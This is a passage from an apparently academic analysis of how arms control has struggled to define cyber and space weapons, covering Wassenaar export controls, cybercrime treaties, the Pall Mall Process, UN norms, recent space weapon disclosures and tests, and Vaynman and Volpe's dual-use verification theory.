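Bratus (2015), in *The Wassenaar Arrangement's intent fallacy*, traced these problems to the phrase "standard execution path". The drafters had wanted a technical test that did not depend on anyone's intentions, but a program's code does not show which of its possible behaviours are standard. That depends on what its programmers meant it to do, and they may disagree or may not have decided. Some features have turned out to be security flaws after more than twenty years. Bratus concluded that the definition in effect covered anything that makes a program do something its programmers did not intend, which includes most repairs. Like the PPWT's definition,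 this one depended on intentions, but on those of the people who wrote the software under attack rather than those of the weapon's builder.

Bratus and colleagues proposed controlling "exfiltration software" instead, meaning software designed to send out data that it did not create, without the informed permission of the data's creator or the computer's user or administrator. This definition fits the drafters' aim better, because a government cannot easily spy on a phone without getting the data off it. But it would do little about sabotage, since a program can wipe a disk without sending anything out.

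### The American draft of 2015

The European Union adopted the Wassenaar wording unchanged in October 2014. The United States published a draft rule in May 2015 that was much stricter than the Wassenaar text required. Companies would have needed a licence to send the listed items anywhere except Canada, with almost no exceptions. The Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed that the controls covered penetration-testing products and "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers". Officials would have looked favourably on sales to most American subsidiaries and to four allied governments. But they would normally have refused a licence for anything that included or supported zero-day exploits or rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder's presence.

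US export law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export. A security company might therefore have needed a licence before one of its engineers could discuss a flaw with a colleague who was a foreign national.

The Bureau received almost 300 comments. Many companies and researchers argued that the entries were inaccurate and covered far more than intended, that licensing would burden ordinary security work, and that the control on technology could cripple research. Clif Burns, an export lawyer, told The Christian Science Monitor, "There isn't usually this much confusion around export control regulations." Even Privacy International, a campaign group that wanted controls on surveillance exports, said in *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015) that the draft lacked strong and clear protections for research.

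Some of these problems, such as the presumption of refusal, came from the American draft and not from the Wassenaar definition. But the Wassenaar text did include the control on technology, so researchers would still have needed official permission to report flaws even under a more generous licensing policy. The United States dropped the draft and renegotiated the text with the other members in 2016 and 2017.

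### The changes of 2017 and the rule of 2021

One of the three main changes that the members published in December 2017 changed the words "operation" and "communication with" to "command and control", so that the entries would focus more closely on tools that people can use maliciously. Another excluded basic software updates that run only with the permission of the computer's owner or administrator, provided the result is not itself intrusion software or a controlled tool.

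The third change exempted technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". Disclosure here means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the repair, or analysing it with them. A researcher therefore needs no licence to send a manufacturer an explanation of a flaw for repair, but may need one to sell the same explanation to a foreign intelligence agency. The exemption does not cover a discussion between academics who have no part in the repair.

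The members left the 2013 definition of intrusion software alone. The table shows how the controls built on it apply to several exports.

| Item sent abroad | 2013 text | 2017 text |
|---|---|---|
| Spy program already on a phone | No licence | No licence |
| System for building and commanding the spy program | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| Commercial penetration-testing toolkit | Licence needed if designed to generate or deliver exploits | The same |
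| Stored exploit without a payload | No licence for the program itself | The same |
| Unpublished report telling a manufacturer how to exploit a flaw | Licence probably needed | No licence |
| Ordinary software updater | Unclear | No licence if the owner or administrator authorises the update |

American officials took almost four more years to write the controls into US law. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021) announced a rule that took effect in March 2022, after a short delay. The rule created an exception that lets companies send the listed items to most countries without a licence. The exception excludes embargoed countries and restricts sales to governments on several US lists of countries of concern. It also restricts sales to private buyers in countries such as China and Russia, though banks, insurers, hospitals and American subsidiaries there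 can still receive most of the items.

An exporter also cannot use the exception if it knows, or has reason to know, that somebody will use the item to affect "the confidentiality, integrity or availability" of information or systems without the owner's or administrator's authorisation. An American company can send a penetration-testing toolkit to a German bank without a licence, but not if it knows that the bank plans to break into a competitor's network. Spyware normally operates without the system owner's permission, so its seller would usually need a licence even to supply a police force in an allied country.

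This combination works better than the definition alone because a seller usually knows its customer, and the seller's government can demand the records. The controls are also much lighter than those proposed in 2015. The Bureau expected about 170 extra licence applications a year, 50 of them under the new intrusion software entries.

### Did the controls reduce sales?

There is little public evidence that the controls reduced sales of surveillance tools. Sellers and their government customers keep most contracts secret, and sales can grow under a licensing system if officials approve them. Mulbry gives the example of BAE Systems, a British company that sold surveillance technology to Saudi Arabia and said its transfers complied with Danish export law, which implements the Wassenaar lists. That technology may not have been intrusion software, but the case shows that an exporter can obey the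 controls and still supply a government accused of persecuting its critics.

*Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) cites a British intelligence estimate that about 100 countries have acquired commercial hacking tools. There is no comparable estimate from 2013, so the figure cannot show how much the trade has grown or whether it would have grown faster without controls. It does show that buyers can find suppliers. Some suppliers are based in countries outside the group, including Israel's NSO Group, which sold its Pegasus spyware abroad under Israeli export licences.

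A German criminal case is better evidence that the controls had some effect. In 2023 prosecutors in Munich charged four former managers of the FinFisher group with selling surveillance software to Turkey without an export licence. The group's companies had already filed for insolvency. The prosecutors could bring the charge because the sale required a licence, but the group's collapse does not mean that its customers stopped buying surveillance software.

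The Wassenaar members have continued to revise their lists despite the war between two of them, Russia and Ukraine. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) lists changes to the entries on lasers, cameras and parachutes, among others, but none to those on intrusion software. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reported in September 2026 that the European Commission had updated its own list to match the 2025 decisions. The members were due to meet again in December 2026, when any further change would need every member's agreement, including Russia's.

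### Misuse of devices

The Budapest Convention, a Council of Europe treaty on cybercrime from 2001, had already dealt with hacking tools in another way. Article 6 requires parties to punish people who produce, sell, import or distribute programs "designed or adapted primarily" for offences such as breaking into computers or damaging data. Prosecutors must also prove that the accused intended the program for use in such an offence. The article does not apply to people who have a tool for other purposes, such as authorised testing or protection of a computer system.

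Under this rule, a consultant does not commit an offence by testing a client's network with Metasploit, but someone who adapts an exploit and sells it to a gang of bank thieves does. A criminal court is more likely to discover intent than a foreign arms inspector, because prosecutors can produce the defendant's messages and payment records.

The clause is much less useful against spyware sold to governments. It covers only acts committed "without right", and a government can give its own police the legal right to hack. A company that supplies the police can say it intended no crime, even if they use the program against journalists. The Budapest Convention also lets parties opt out of most of Article 6, though they must still punish the sale and distribution of stolen passwords and similar access codes.

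The Budapest Convention has been in force since 2004 and has about 80 parties. Russia never joined it and proposed a United Nations treaty instead. The General Assembly adopted the resulting convention without a vote in December 2024. Its clause on misuse of devices, Article 11, closely follows the one in the Budapest Convention. Governments that had disagreed about information weapons for more than twenty years thus accepted common wording on hacking tools once that wording required criminal intent and did not restrict their own operations. More than sixty states signed the new convention when it opened in Hanoi in October 2025. It takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification.

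### The Pall Mall Process

Britain and France took up sales to governments more directly in February 2024, when they launched the Pall Mall Process in London. It deals with "commercial cyber intrusion capabilities", a category that, according to the British trade association techUK (2025), includes vulnerability research and exploit development as well as malware and hacking for hire. A licensing rule based on this category would be even broader than the American draft of 2015. The breadth causes less trouble here because the process does not prohibit or license anything. Its founding declaration, the UK government's *The Pall Mall Process* (2024), accepts that states have a legitimate need for such tools.

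In April 2025 the participants agreed on a code of practice for states, which 27 countries have signed. The UK government's *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025) describes it as "voluntary and non-binding". The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Next Phase of Pall Mall Process Begins on Governance of Hacking Tools* points out that the code neither stops governments from buying high-risk spyware nor requires them to tell manufacturers about the zero-days they buy. The Center also fears that the code's references to "researcher controls" could lead to restrictive licensing, much as researchers feared in 2015. A critique in Lawfare finds no clear measure of the "responsible use" that the process promotes. The participants have avoided defining a forbidden tool, but they still need to agree on what responsible use means.

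*Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms* (Martin, 2026) reports that fourteen governments adopted the guidelines on 11 November 2026. Under the guidelines, companies should vet their customers, build in technical safeguards, and stop sales and support when there is a credible risk of serious misuse. Companies face no penalties for ignoring them. The participants expect governments, which buy the tools and license their export, to apply pressure, so the process still relies partly on controls like Wassenaar's.

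The United States backed the guidelines. Campaigners had wanted stronger measures, including mandatory "kill switches" for disabling a tool remotely, Natalia Krapiva of Access Now told Starks in *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process* (2026). Earlier in 2026, the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, an industry coalition, had examined the code for states. Its *International Cybersecurity Thermometer inches higher in 2026* (2026) reported little evidence that any signatory had changed its behaviour, and found spyware companies or their infrastructure in seven signatory countries, including the United States and France. A year or so is a short time for governments to change their purchasing and licensing. But Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center told Starks that the process has no real reporting mechanism, so outsiders cannot consistently track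 what each government has done.

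## 2015 to 2026, rules of behaviour in place of weapon definitions

In 2015, experts from twenty countries agreed at the United Nations on eleven voluntary norms for how states should use information technology, without defining a cyber weapon. Western governments brought the same method to the United Nations debate on space in 2020. Krepon had argued in 2010 that conduct in space mattered more than definitions, but the European code of conduct had collapsed in 2015.

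A behavioural norm still has to define something. It can define an act, such as flying close to another country's satellite without consent. It can define a target, such as a hospital's computers, and prohibit every kind of attack on it. Or it can define a consequence, such as debris that stays in orbit for years. Observers can often establish these things afterwards without knowing why anyone built the equipment.

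### The eleven cyber norms

The experts, who included Americans, Russians and Chinese, recommended that states should:

1. cooperate to make information technology more secure and to prevent practices that states accept are harmful;
2. consider all the relevant information after an incident, including its context and the difficulty of identifying the culprit;
3. not knowingly let anyone use their territory to commit internationally wrongful acts with information technology;
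4. exchange information and help one another prosecute terrorists and criminals who use the technology;
5. respect human rights online, including privacy and freedom of expression;
6. not carry out or support activity that breaks international law and intentionally damages critical infrastructure or stops it from serving the public;
7. protect their own critical infrastructure;
8. answer appropriate requests for help from a state whose critical infrastructure is under attack;
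9. protect the supply chain, and try to prevent the spread of malicious tools and techniques and the use of harmful hidden functions;
10. encourage people to report vulnerabilities responsibly, and share remedies;
11. not harm other states' authorised computer emergency response teams, or use their own teams for malicious activity abroad.

Only the norms on territory, critical infrastructure and emergency teams describe what states should not do. The norm on emergency teams is the easiest to apply because a government can publish a list of its teams, so everyone knows which networks to avoid.

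The norm on critical infrastructure can cover an act that a weapon definition misses, as in the December 2015 attack on Ukraine's electricity grid. The attackers stole operators' passwords, took over control-room computers through remote access software and manually opened circuit breakers, which cut off about 225,000 customers. They also wiped some computers, but that did not cut the power. Under Herr's model the remote access software was not a weapon, because it had no destructive payload. The norm applies whatever software the attackers used, because they deliberately stopped a power company from serving the public. But the norm did not prevent the attack. Ukraine, and later the United States and Britain, blamed Russia, and a Russian expert had accepted the norms only months earlier. Russia denied responsibility, and the norms provide no penalty and no body to judge such a dispute.

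The norm on malicious tools raises the problem of definition again, because the experts did not say how to tell a malicious tool from a penetration-testing toolkit. A government can apply the norm to exports by checking who the buyer is, as the American rule of 2021 does, but the norm does not require it to give up any of its own tools.

### A permanent body for cyber norms

In December 2015 the General Assembly called on all members to follow the experts' report. The next expert group failed to agree on a report in 2017, mainly because its members disagreed about how the law of self-defence and armed conflict applied to computer networks. In 2018 the Assembly set up two competing bodies, a new expert group proposed by the United States and a Russian-sponsored "open-ended working group" that any member state could join. Both reaffirmed the eleven norms in 2021.

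A second open-ended working group met from 2021 to 2025. According to Digital Watch's *UN OEWG 2021-2025 11th substantive session* (2025), its mandate was to develop the norms further, discuss how to carry them out, study threats and consider a regular forum for talks. At the last session, in July 2025, many delegations insisted on keeping their own wording and deleting their opponents'. Digital Watch recorded that the chairman, Burhan Gafoor of Singapore, warned that this would not lead to agreement. He presented a final text as a "finely balanced package" and asked for only small changes. The group adopted it by consensus on 11 July, according to Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5* (2025).

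The main result was a permanent "global mechanism" for discussing cybersecurity, which takes over from the working group. It holds a full meeting each year, has separate groups for particular problems and for helping countries build their defences, and comes up for review every five years. It decides by consensus, so one government can block a new norm or a clearer version of an old one. CADE's *OEWG 2021-2025 adopts its Final Report* notes that the recommendations in every area call for continued discussion. None of them bans a tool or sets up a procedure for deciding whether a state has broken a norm. The new body preserved the eleven norms for Western governments and kept open the possibility of negotiating binding obligations later for Russia.

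### The United Nations talks on space since 2020

In December 2020 the General Assembly adopted a British-led resolution on responsible behaviour in space by 164 votes to 12, with Russia and China among those opposed. It invited governments to describe which actions they considered responsible, irresponsible or threatening, without asking them to define a weapon. Governments could include threats from the ground as well as from orbit.

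In April 2022 the United States promised not to carry out destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles, five months after Russia destroyed one of its own satellites and endangered the crew of the International Space Station. Observers can apply this rule without a general definition of a space weapon, because they need only establish that a missile broke up a satellite in a test.

An open-ended working group on space threats met four times in 2022 and 2023. Azcárate Ortega proposed her distinction between dual-use and dual-purpose objects to this group. Delegations discussed rules against approaching satellites without consent, interfering with those used to control nuclear forces, and disrupting services on which civilians depend. The group ended without an agreed report after Russia objected.

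Meanwhile, Russia sponsored a group of experts from 25 countries to consider elements of a binding treaty. An earlier group with a similar task had failed in 2019 when the United States would not accept its draft report. The new group agreed on a report in August 2024, with sections on both weapons and behaviour. The agreement was modest because the experts recorded possible elements of a treaty without having to choose among them.

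By then the General Assembly had approved two further working groups, a British-sponsored one on behaviour and a Russian-sponsored one on a treaty. Governments merged them into a single group on PAROS "in all its aspects", which can discuss both subjects until 2028. Jessica West of Project Ploughshares, a Canadian peace research organisation, followed the first session in April 2025. In *Open in Name Only*, West (2025) explains that the merger was supposed to let states move beyond the choice between limiting behaviour and limiting weapons, but the session became stuck in old disagreements. The July session made "only cautious progress", according to a later article that West co-wrote. Delegates kept the process going by compromising on procedure, but they restricted outside groups' participation and avoided addressing some of the main threats.

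The group met again in Geneva from 6 to 10 July 2026. The Philippine delegation spoke about protecting the satellite services that civilians and humanitarian organisations use, and about restraint in activities that might cause interference, according to the country's space agency, PhilSA (2026). In August the European Union told the Conference on Disarmament that it wanted norms of responsible behaviour alongside future binding agreements, according to The Brussels Times' *EU warns of rising threats in space* (2026). That position leaves room for a compromise with Russia and China, but the working group had not reached one by the end of the year. Newsroom America's *UN Space Arms Talks Stall as Military Space Race Accelerates* (2026), summarising a report by the trade publication Breaking Defense, says the delegations left Geneva in December having achieved very little in two years of talks.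 West said the rival governments seemed to be living in two different worlds.

### Disputes over the new words

The eleven cyber norms do not define "critical infrastructure". An expert group's 2021 guidance gives examples such as energy, water, health care and electoral processes, but leaves each state to decide for itself. The United States recognises sixteen critical sectors, including commercial facilities such as casinos and film studios. A narrow list leaves important services unprotected, but adding more sectors turns minor attacks into breaches of an international norm. A government planning an operation abroad may also not know which sectors the target state has listed.

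Only radio law defines "harmful interference". The international Radio Regulations apply the term to interference that endangers a safety service, or that seriously degrades, obstructs or repeatedly interrupts a radio service operating under the rules. This covers most serious jamming, but the treaty behind the regulations leaves states largely free to operate military radio equipment as they choose. The Outer Space Treaty uses almost the same phrase for all space activities but doesn't define it. States have not agreed whether the phrase covers photographing another satellite, following it for months or forcing it to move.

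In December 2021 China complained to the United Nations that its space station had twice steered away from Starlink internet satellites, operated by the American company SpaceX, and that the encounters had endangered its astronauts. The United States replied that it had not found a significant risk of collision and would have warned China if it had. A rule against dangerous approaches could have settled whether these encounters were dangerous only if it set a minimum distance or a maximum probability of collision. The five "tenets of responsible behavior" that the Pentagon issued that year refer to "safe separation" but don't give a number.

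Numerical limits on how close satellites may come to each other would help more with safety than with identifying hostile intent. In October 2026 a Russian military satellite approached a commercial satellite belonging to ICEYE US, a radar imaging company, and analysts thought it might have been rehearsing an attack. The Russian defence ministry did not comment. A minimum distance would make it possible to judge whether the Russian satellite came too close, even if nobody could prove what its operators intended. But a government that wants to inspect foreign spacecraft at close range, as the United States does in geosynchronous orbit, has a reason to resist such a limit.

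Governments also disagree about what a "threat" is. In 2022 Russian diplomats told United Nations meetings that commercial satellites helping Ukraine's army could become legitimate targets. Many Western officials took this as a threat to civilian companies. Russia could answer that it was describing the law of targeting, under which a satellite can become a military objective if an army uses it. The 2014 draft of the PPWT treats a threat as a clearly expressed intention to use force, so a silent approach by an armed satellite might not qualify, even though many defence planners would consider it more threatening than a stated intention.

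Russia and China object to the word "responsible", arguing that it is subjective and that the countries with the most influence and the best tracking equipment will decide whose conduct is irresponsible. This is partly true, because the governments that see most of what happens in orbit also choose which incidents to publicise. But the objection applies less to rules with a physical test, such as a count of the debris from a collision, which does not require judging whether anyone acted responsibly.

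### Should the rules be voluntary?

Russia and China's more basic complaint is that a voluntary norm leaves every weapon lawful. A state can accept all the proposed rules about distance, debris and notification and still fill an orbit with interceptors. It can also abandon a norm without the formal withdrawal a treaty requires. Russian and Chinese diplomats add that rules for using force responsibly in space may make fighting there seem normal, and that years of discussing norms delay a treaty.

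Western governments reply that a treaty like the PPWT would leave out ground-based missiles and that nobody could verify it. A norm can cover an act wherever it starts, take effect at once and later become law. They can also argue that norms strengthen warnings and complaints, because an operator cannot easily claim to have misunderstood once governments have said in advance that they regard a certain approach as dangerous. West and Doucet support only part of this reply. They consider norms essential for safety in peacetime but insufficient for stability between rivals preparing for war. Most of the arms control agreements they examined restrict both hardware and behaviour.

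Russia has also promoted a voluntary rule. In 2004 it promised not to be the first country to place weapons in outer space, and since 2014 the General Assembly has repeatedly encouraged other states to make the same promise. The United States argues that the pledge does not define a weapon in space and that nobody can confirm compliance. Both criticisms are correct, and they apply because the pledge limits objects. Russia accepts voluntary limits on placing weapons, while Western governments accept them on acts, so the dispute is only partly about whether rules should be binding.

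### The Security Council votes of 2024

In February 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear anti-satellite weapon, which Russia denied. The United States and Japan then asked the Security Council to affirm the ban on placing nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, set out in Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty. Their draft resolution also called on states not to develop such weapons for placement in orbit, although Article IV does not forbid developing them.

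Before the vote on 24 April, Russia and China proposed an amendment calling on states to prevent, for all time, the placement of weapons of any kind in space and the threat or use of force there. Seven members voted for it, seven voted against and one abstained, so it failed to get the nine votes it needed. Thirteen members then supported the original text and China abstained, but Russia vetoed it. On 20 May, Russia put forward its own draft covering weapons of any kind, and the Council again split seven to seven with one abstention.

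Russia argued that the American text covered only weapons that the Outer Space Treaty already banned. Western members saw the Russian proposals as an attempt to distract attention from the veto. Governments could apply the American draft to the alleged Russian device without settling a new definition, because they had understood "weapons of mass destruction" since 1948 to include nuclear weapons. To apply the Russian draft, they would have had to decide whether it covered jammers, missile interceptors and servicing craft. But Russia could have accepted the narrower promise while continuing to press for its extension to all weapons.

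During the debate in May, the American representative said that another satellite, launched by Russia four days earlier, was probably an anti-satellite weapon. In November 2026, German media reported that Russia was preparing to launch a nuclear-armed satellite. Russia did not comment.

### The American disclosure of September 2026

On 14 September 2026 Troy Meink, the secretary of the US Air Force, told a conference that the United States "now has on-orbit space control weapons" able to defend its forces. *Meink: U.S. Has Orbiting Space Control Weapons* (Smith, 2026) reports that no public official had said so before. A Space Force spokesperson told ABC News that commanders could use the weapons for "offensive and defensive purposes" (*Air Force secretary acknowledges the US has weapons in space*, 2026). Meink would not say what the weapons did, and the government did not disclose their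 type, their number or when it had put them in orbit.

Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation suggested that Meink might mean jammers. She told Smith that Russia and China had jammers in orbit and that she assumed the United States did too. She said that jammers would not have surprised her, but that no government had previously admitted to putting in space "an actually designed weapon — not a satellite with a counterspace capability". Purpose-based definitions rely on this distinction. It was easy to apply here because the owner had announced the purpose, but outsiders still could not identify the satellites.

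China urged the United States to "stop preparing for war" in space, according to The Straits Times' *China urges US to ‘stop preparing for war in outer space’* (2026). Russia said space must be "free from any weapon", eNCA's *China warns against space 'battlefield' after US says weapons deployed* (2026) reported. China apparently fired a weapon from orbit within two months of these statements.

### The Chinese test of October 2026

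Reuters first reported the test on 1 December, citing four unnamed people. The test took place in late October, a few hundred kilometres above the Earth, according to the Reuters story in The Straits Times, *China tested new space weapon in orbit in October, sources say* (2026). A Pentagon official confirmed that the department knew about a Chinese space weapon test and said the United States also had weapons in space. The Chinese embassy in Washington said it was not aware of any test and would not say whether China had weapons in space.

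Three days later Reuters published more details from three unnamed people. They said a satellite called Shiyan-33, about the size of a large car, had fired a projectile towards a missile launched from Earth. Reuters called this the first publicly known demonstration of this ability. Chinese state media had described the satellite's work as scientific experiments on the space environment. Two of Reuters' sources said American officials also saw the weapon as a danger to satellites, according to The Straits Times' *China fired satellite weapon at missile in unprecedented space test, sources say* (2026).

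Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, discussed the test openly on 5 December at a defence forum in California. He said China's "brazenness" in using a weapon from space had surprised him, and called it "the first time ever". He described the weapon as a space-based payload for air and missile defence, and said China had tried to hide its launch behind a launch from the surface. If he meant that no country had fired a weapon from space before, he was wrong, because the Soviet Union fired a gun from a space station in 1975. In 2020, American officials also accused Russia of releasing a projectile from a satellite.

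American officials have thus confirmed on the record that China used a weapon from space and that it was meant for missile defence, but China has not. Reports of Shiyan-33's role and of the attempt to hit a missile come mainly from unnamed people. Altman (2026), in *New Details On China’s Orbital Missile Interceptor Test From America’s Top Commander*, pointed out that Paparo's account left it unclear whether the missile from the ground was the target or only cover for the test. Independent observers found that the satellite's path matched a reported missile test from Taiyuan, in northern China, on 31 October, but Trevithick (2026), in *This Chinese Satellite Just Fired A Space-Based Anti-Missile Interceptor*, notes that nobody has confirmed a link.

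Reuters could not determine whether the projectile hit anything. Two of its sources said the test did not create a dangerous debris field, but this does not prove a miss, because a missile heading for a target on Earth moves too slowly to stay in orbit and most of its fragments would soon fall back. ABC News' *China tested space weapon in October* (2026), which had two sources of its own, described the test as probably not explosive, but an interceptor can destroy a missile simply by colliding with it.

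Commercial photographs alone did not identify the weapon. A satellite belonging to the American company Vantor photographed Shiyan-33 from about 50 kilometres away in August, two months before the test, and again in November. The images show solar panels spanning ten metres and what Vantor believes are movable thrusters and an antenna. An analyst at another imaging company, HEO, saw protrusions that consistently pointed in the direction of travel. Many harmless satellites also have large panels and thrusters. This counts against Baines's hope that inspectors could recognise a weapon by its form, though closer images might have shown more.

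### Which definitions would cover the weapons

The table shows whether the earlier definitions cover the Chinese system as Reuters described it and the American weapons if they are jammers, as Samson guessed.

| Text or author | Chinese interceptor | American weapon, if a jammer |
|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty, Article IV | No, unless its warhead is nuclear or another weapon of mass destruction | No |
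| Soviet draft of 1983 | Yes | Unclear |
| China's proposal in the Geneva committee | Yes if designed to attack satellites; doubtful if designed only for missiles above the atmosphere | Yes if designed to disrupt satellites |
| Venezuela's proposal of 1988 | Yes | Probably not if the target is undamaged |
| PPWT, both drafts | Yes | Yes |
| Baines | Yes | No if the damage is not lasting |
| Hitchens | Yes | Probably not |

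The ABM Treaty would have barred the United States and the Soviet Union from testing such an interceptor in orbit against long-range missiles, but China was never a party and the treaty ended in 2002.

China would have broken its own proposed treaty, the PPWT, by putting the interceptor in orbit, although firing it at a Chinese missile would not have broken the treaty's ban on force. The breach would have been difficult to prove before the test, because China could have pointed to the satellite's scientific mission from the launch in March until late October, and the PPWT gave nobody the right to inspect the satellite.

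The rules of behaviour cover much less. The projectile did not strike another country's satellite, and according to available accounts it left no lasting debris. The American promise of 2022 covers missiles fired at satellites, so it would not have applied to China's test even if China had made the same promise. A rule requiring governments to announce weapon tests in orbit would have applied whether or not the projectile hit. Meink said on 5 December that the United States had also tested weapons in space, but declined to say what kind.

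## Was the missing definition the cause of failure?

Governments have agreed to arms control treaties that do not define the weapons they limit. The Outer Space Treaty does not define "weapon", and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which almost every country has joined, does not define "nuclear weapon". Russia and China defined a space weapon in their proposed treaty, the PPWT, but it has not been adopted. A definition is neither necessary nor sufficient for an agreement. Trouble with definitions may still be a sign of another problem. Negotiators may struggle to define a weapon because the military and civilian versions of the technology are too alike for any limit to work. Or they may complain about definitions because their governments do not want a limit.

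### Detecting cheating and keeping secrets

In *Dual Use Deception*, the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe (2023) attribute the failure of arms control mainly to the technology itself. Each party to an agreement needs enough information to detect cheating by the others, but the inspections that provide it may also reveal secrets useful to an enemy. Vaynman and Volpe argue that two properties of a technology determine how severe this trade-off is.

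Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones. It depends on whether the two versions look different, whether engineers develop them differently, whether armed forces deploy theirs in a recognisable pattern, and how quickly an owner can convert one into the other. A battleship has heavy guns and armour that no cargo ship carries, so foreign intelligence services can recognise one under construction. A vat of nerve agent looks much like a vat of antifreeze, so inspectors have to enter the plant and take a sample to tell which it is.

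Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. It depends on how many jobs the technology does and how cheap it is to adopt. An inspector who visits a commercial drone factory to check for armed drones will also see how the company builds its other drones, some of which the army may buy. An inspector at a nuclear power station learns very little about the country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from nuclear plants, but they did not mention a wider military risk.

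Vaynman and Volpe tested the argument on 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons. They wrote a case study of each, scored it high or low on each property, and recorded any attempts to limit it. They divided five of the technologies into two periods because these had changed enough over time, which makes 29 cases.

| Type of technology | Cases | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
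| Easy to distinguish, narrow use | 2 | Few technical obstacles to agreement | Agreements on long-range missiles and on nuclear weapons in orbit |
| Hard to distinguish, narrow use | 6 | Narrow agreements, usually with intrusive inspections | Agreements on nuclear, chemical and early biological weapons; none in the other three cases |
| Easy to distinguish, wide use | 16 | Agreements that avoid or restrict inspections | Many agreements, checked by national intelligence or limited inspections |
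| Hard to distinguish, wide use | 5 | Almost no agreements | Only the Biological Weapons Convention |

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows that a treaty can work around a missing definition. William Foster, its chief American negotiator, told senators it was "not possible" to define the prohibited activities comprehensively. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb. The negotiators therefore prohibited most countries from making nuclear weapons, but allowed them to produce nuclear material and required inspections of their civilian plants. Governments could accept the inspections because nuclear plants are largely separate from other military activities.

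Some of the best evidence comes from long-range rockets, because the technology changed while the American and Soviet governments stayed the same. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft, so American officials wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s Soviet missiles stood in hardened silos, while space launchers had become larger and flew from well-known sites. American analysts could now tell them apart, and the United States dropped its demand for inspections before the two governments agreed on limits. The Soviet Union had also caught up in missile numbers by then, which gave both sides another reason to agree but does not explain why the Americans stopped asking to inspect space launch sites.

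### The "dead zone"

Vaynman and Volpe describe a "dead zone" for arms control, where a technology is widely used and its military and civilian uses are hard to distinguish. The five cases in it are cyber weapons since 1969, space technology since 1970, biotechnology since 1953, drones since 2006 and motor vehicles since 1885. Catching cheating in these fields would require more monitoring than in most others, and that monitoring would reveal more secrets.

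The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is the exception. Its negotiators left out inspections because the Soviet Union would not have accepted them. The United States signed anyway because it saw little military use for biological weapons, had already decided to give up its own, and assumed that Moscow had little reason to cheat. The secret Soviet programme proved that assumption wrong. Talks on adding inspections, which biotechnology companies strongly opposed, failed in the early 2000s. Vaynman and Volpe count the case as moderate support for their theory because the treaty was hard to verify. But it also shows that governments will ban a weapon they cannot reliably identify if they think they can do without it.

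In their account, space technology moved into the dead zone around 1970. Early satellites each did one job, so a weather satellite could not be turned into a spy satellite, let alone a weapon, and many spy satellites could be recognised by their polar orbits. After the Apollo Moon landings, crewed spaceflight turned to space stations and the Space Shuttle, which could manoeuvre around other spacecraft in more ways. This made it harder for outsiders to rule out military uses, as in the dispute over the Shuttle. Armed forces and companies also began to use satellites for many more purposes, so inspections would have revealed more sensitive information. The Reagan administration's 1984 report to Congress cited both problems as reasons for rejecting a comprehensive ban on anti-satellite weapons.

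The change was real, but it explains less about the agreements than Vaynman and Volpe suggest. The Outer Space Treaty limited only nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction in orbit. American officials thought neither side had much reason to cheat, because ballistic missiles delivered warheads more cheaply and effectively. The United States and the Soviet Union did not ban conventional anti-satellite weapons in that period, although satellites were still easy to tell apart. After 1970 they did agree on a limit, the ABM Treaty of 1972, which prohibited space-based missile defences for thirty years. Vaynman and Volpe discuss that treaty under the earlier period and write that nothing has limited military competition in space since the mid-1970s.

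### How far the study can be trusted

The authors scored the cases themselves, and some of their choices affect the result. They scored chemical technology and modern biotechnology identically, as hard to distinguish, little used by armed forces as a weapon, and widely used in industry. Yet they placed chemical weapons in the group where they expected narrow agreements with inspections, and biotechnology in the dead zone. They decided by asking whether military or commercial concerns had mattered more in each negotiation. That question is reasonable, but they were using evidence from the negotiations to choose the prediction that the negotiations were supposed to test. If both cases belonged in the dead zone, two of the six cases there would have produced treaties, one with intrusive inspections.

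They also treated failures differently in different groups. They called the lack of limits on hypersonic vehicles a neutral case because other factors made arms control unattractive, although the theory allows for agreements in that group. Yet they counted the lack of a cyber agreement as strong support, although other factors could have made that unattractive too. They also counted export controls on drones, including those of the Wassenaar Arrangement, as an agreement, but their cyber case omits the controls on intrusion software that Wassenaar members adopted in 2013.

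Five cases are too few to estimate how much each property matters, and some are less informative than others. Motor vehicles are a weak test because few governments can ever have wanted a treaty limiting them. Vaynman and Volpe avoided this problem elsewhere by excluding railways, semiconductors and other supporting technologies, partly because nobody had seriously tried to limit them and including them would have made the theory look stronger than it was.

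What governments wanted is the hardest factor to hold constant. Vaynman and Volpe accept that power and politics also affect agreements, and do not claim that technology determines the outcome. Their study gives good reason to think that dual use makes some limits much harder to verify, but it cannot show whether the United States and Russia would have banned space or cyber weapons if verification had been easy.

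### What experts say about cyber weapons

*Challenges for Cyber Arms Control* (Reinhold, Pleil and Reuter, 2023) combines a literature review with expert interviews to find out what stands in the way of cyber arms control. *Sanction the use of cyberweapons, not the weapons themselves* (2024), a summary from ESMT Berlin, the business school where Pleil works, lists six obstacles: missing definitions, dual use, verification, rapid technical change, the role of private companies, and a lack of political will. The 2023 paper also examines the spread of cyber weapons and the difficulty of attributing attacks.

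One expert called the lack of a clear definition the main challenge. Another pointed out that the techniques for defending a system are much the same as those for attacking it. A third thought the military, intelligence and commercial uses of cyber weapons were so valuable that governments were "not going to give up the advantage". One interviewee said that creating an international body that could verify an agreement was now more a question of political will.

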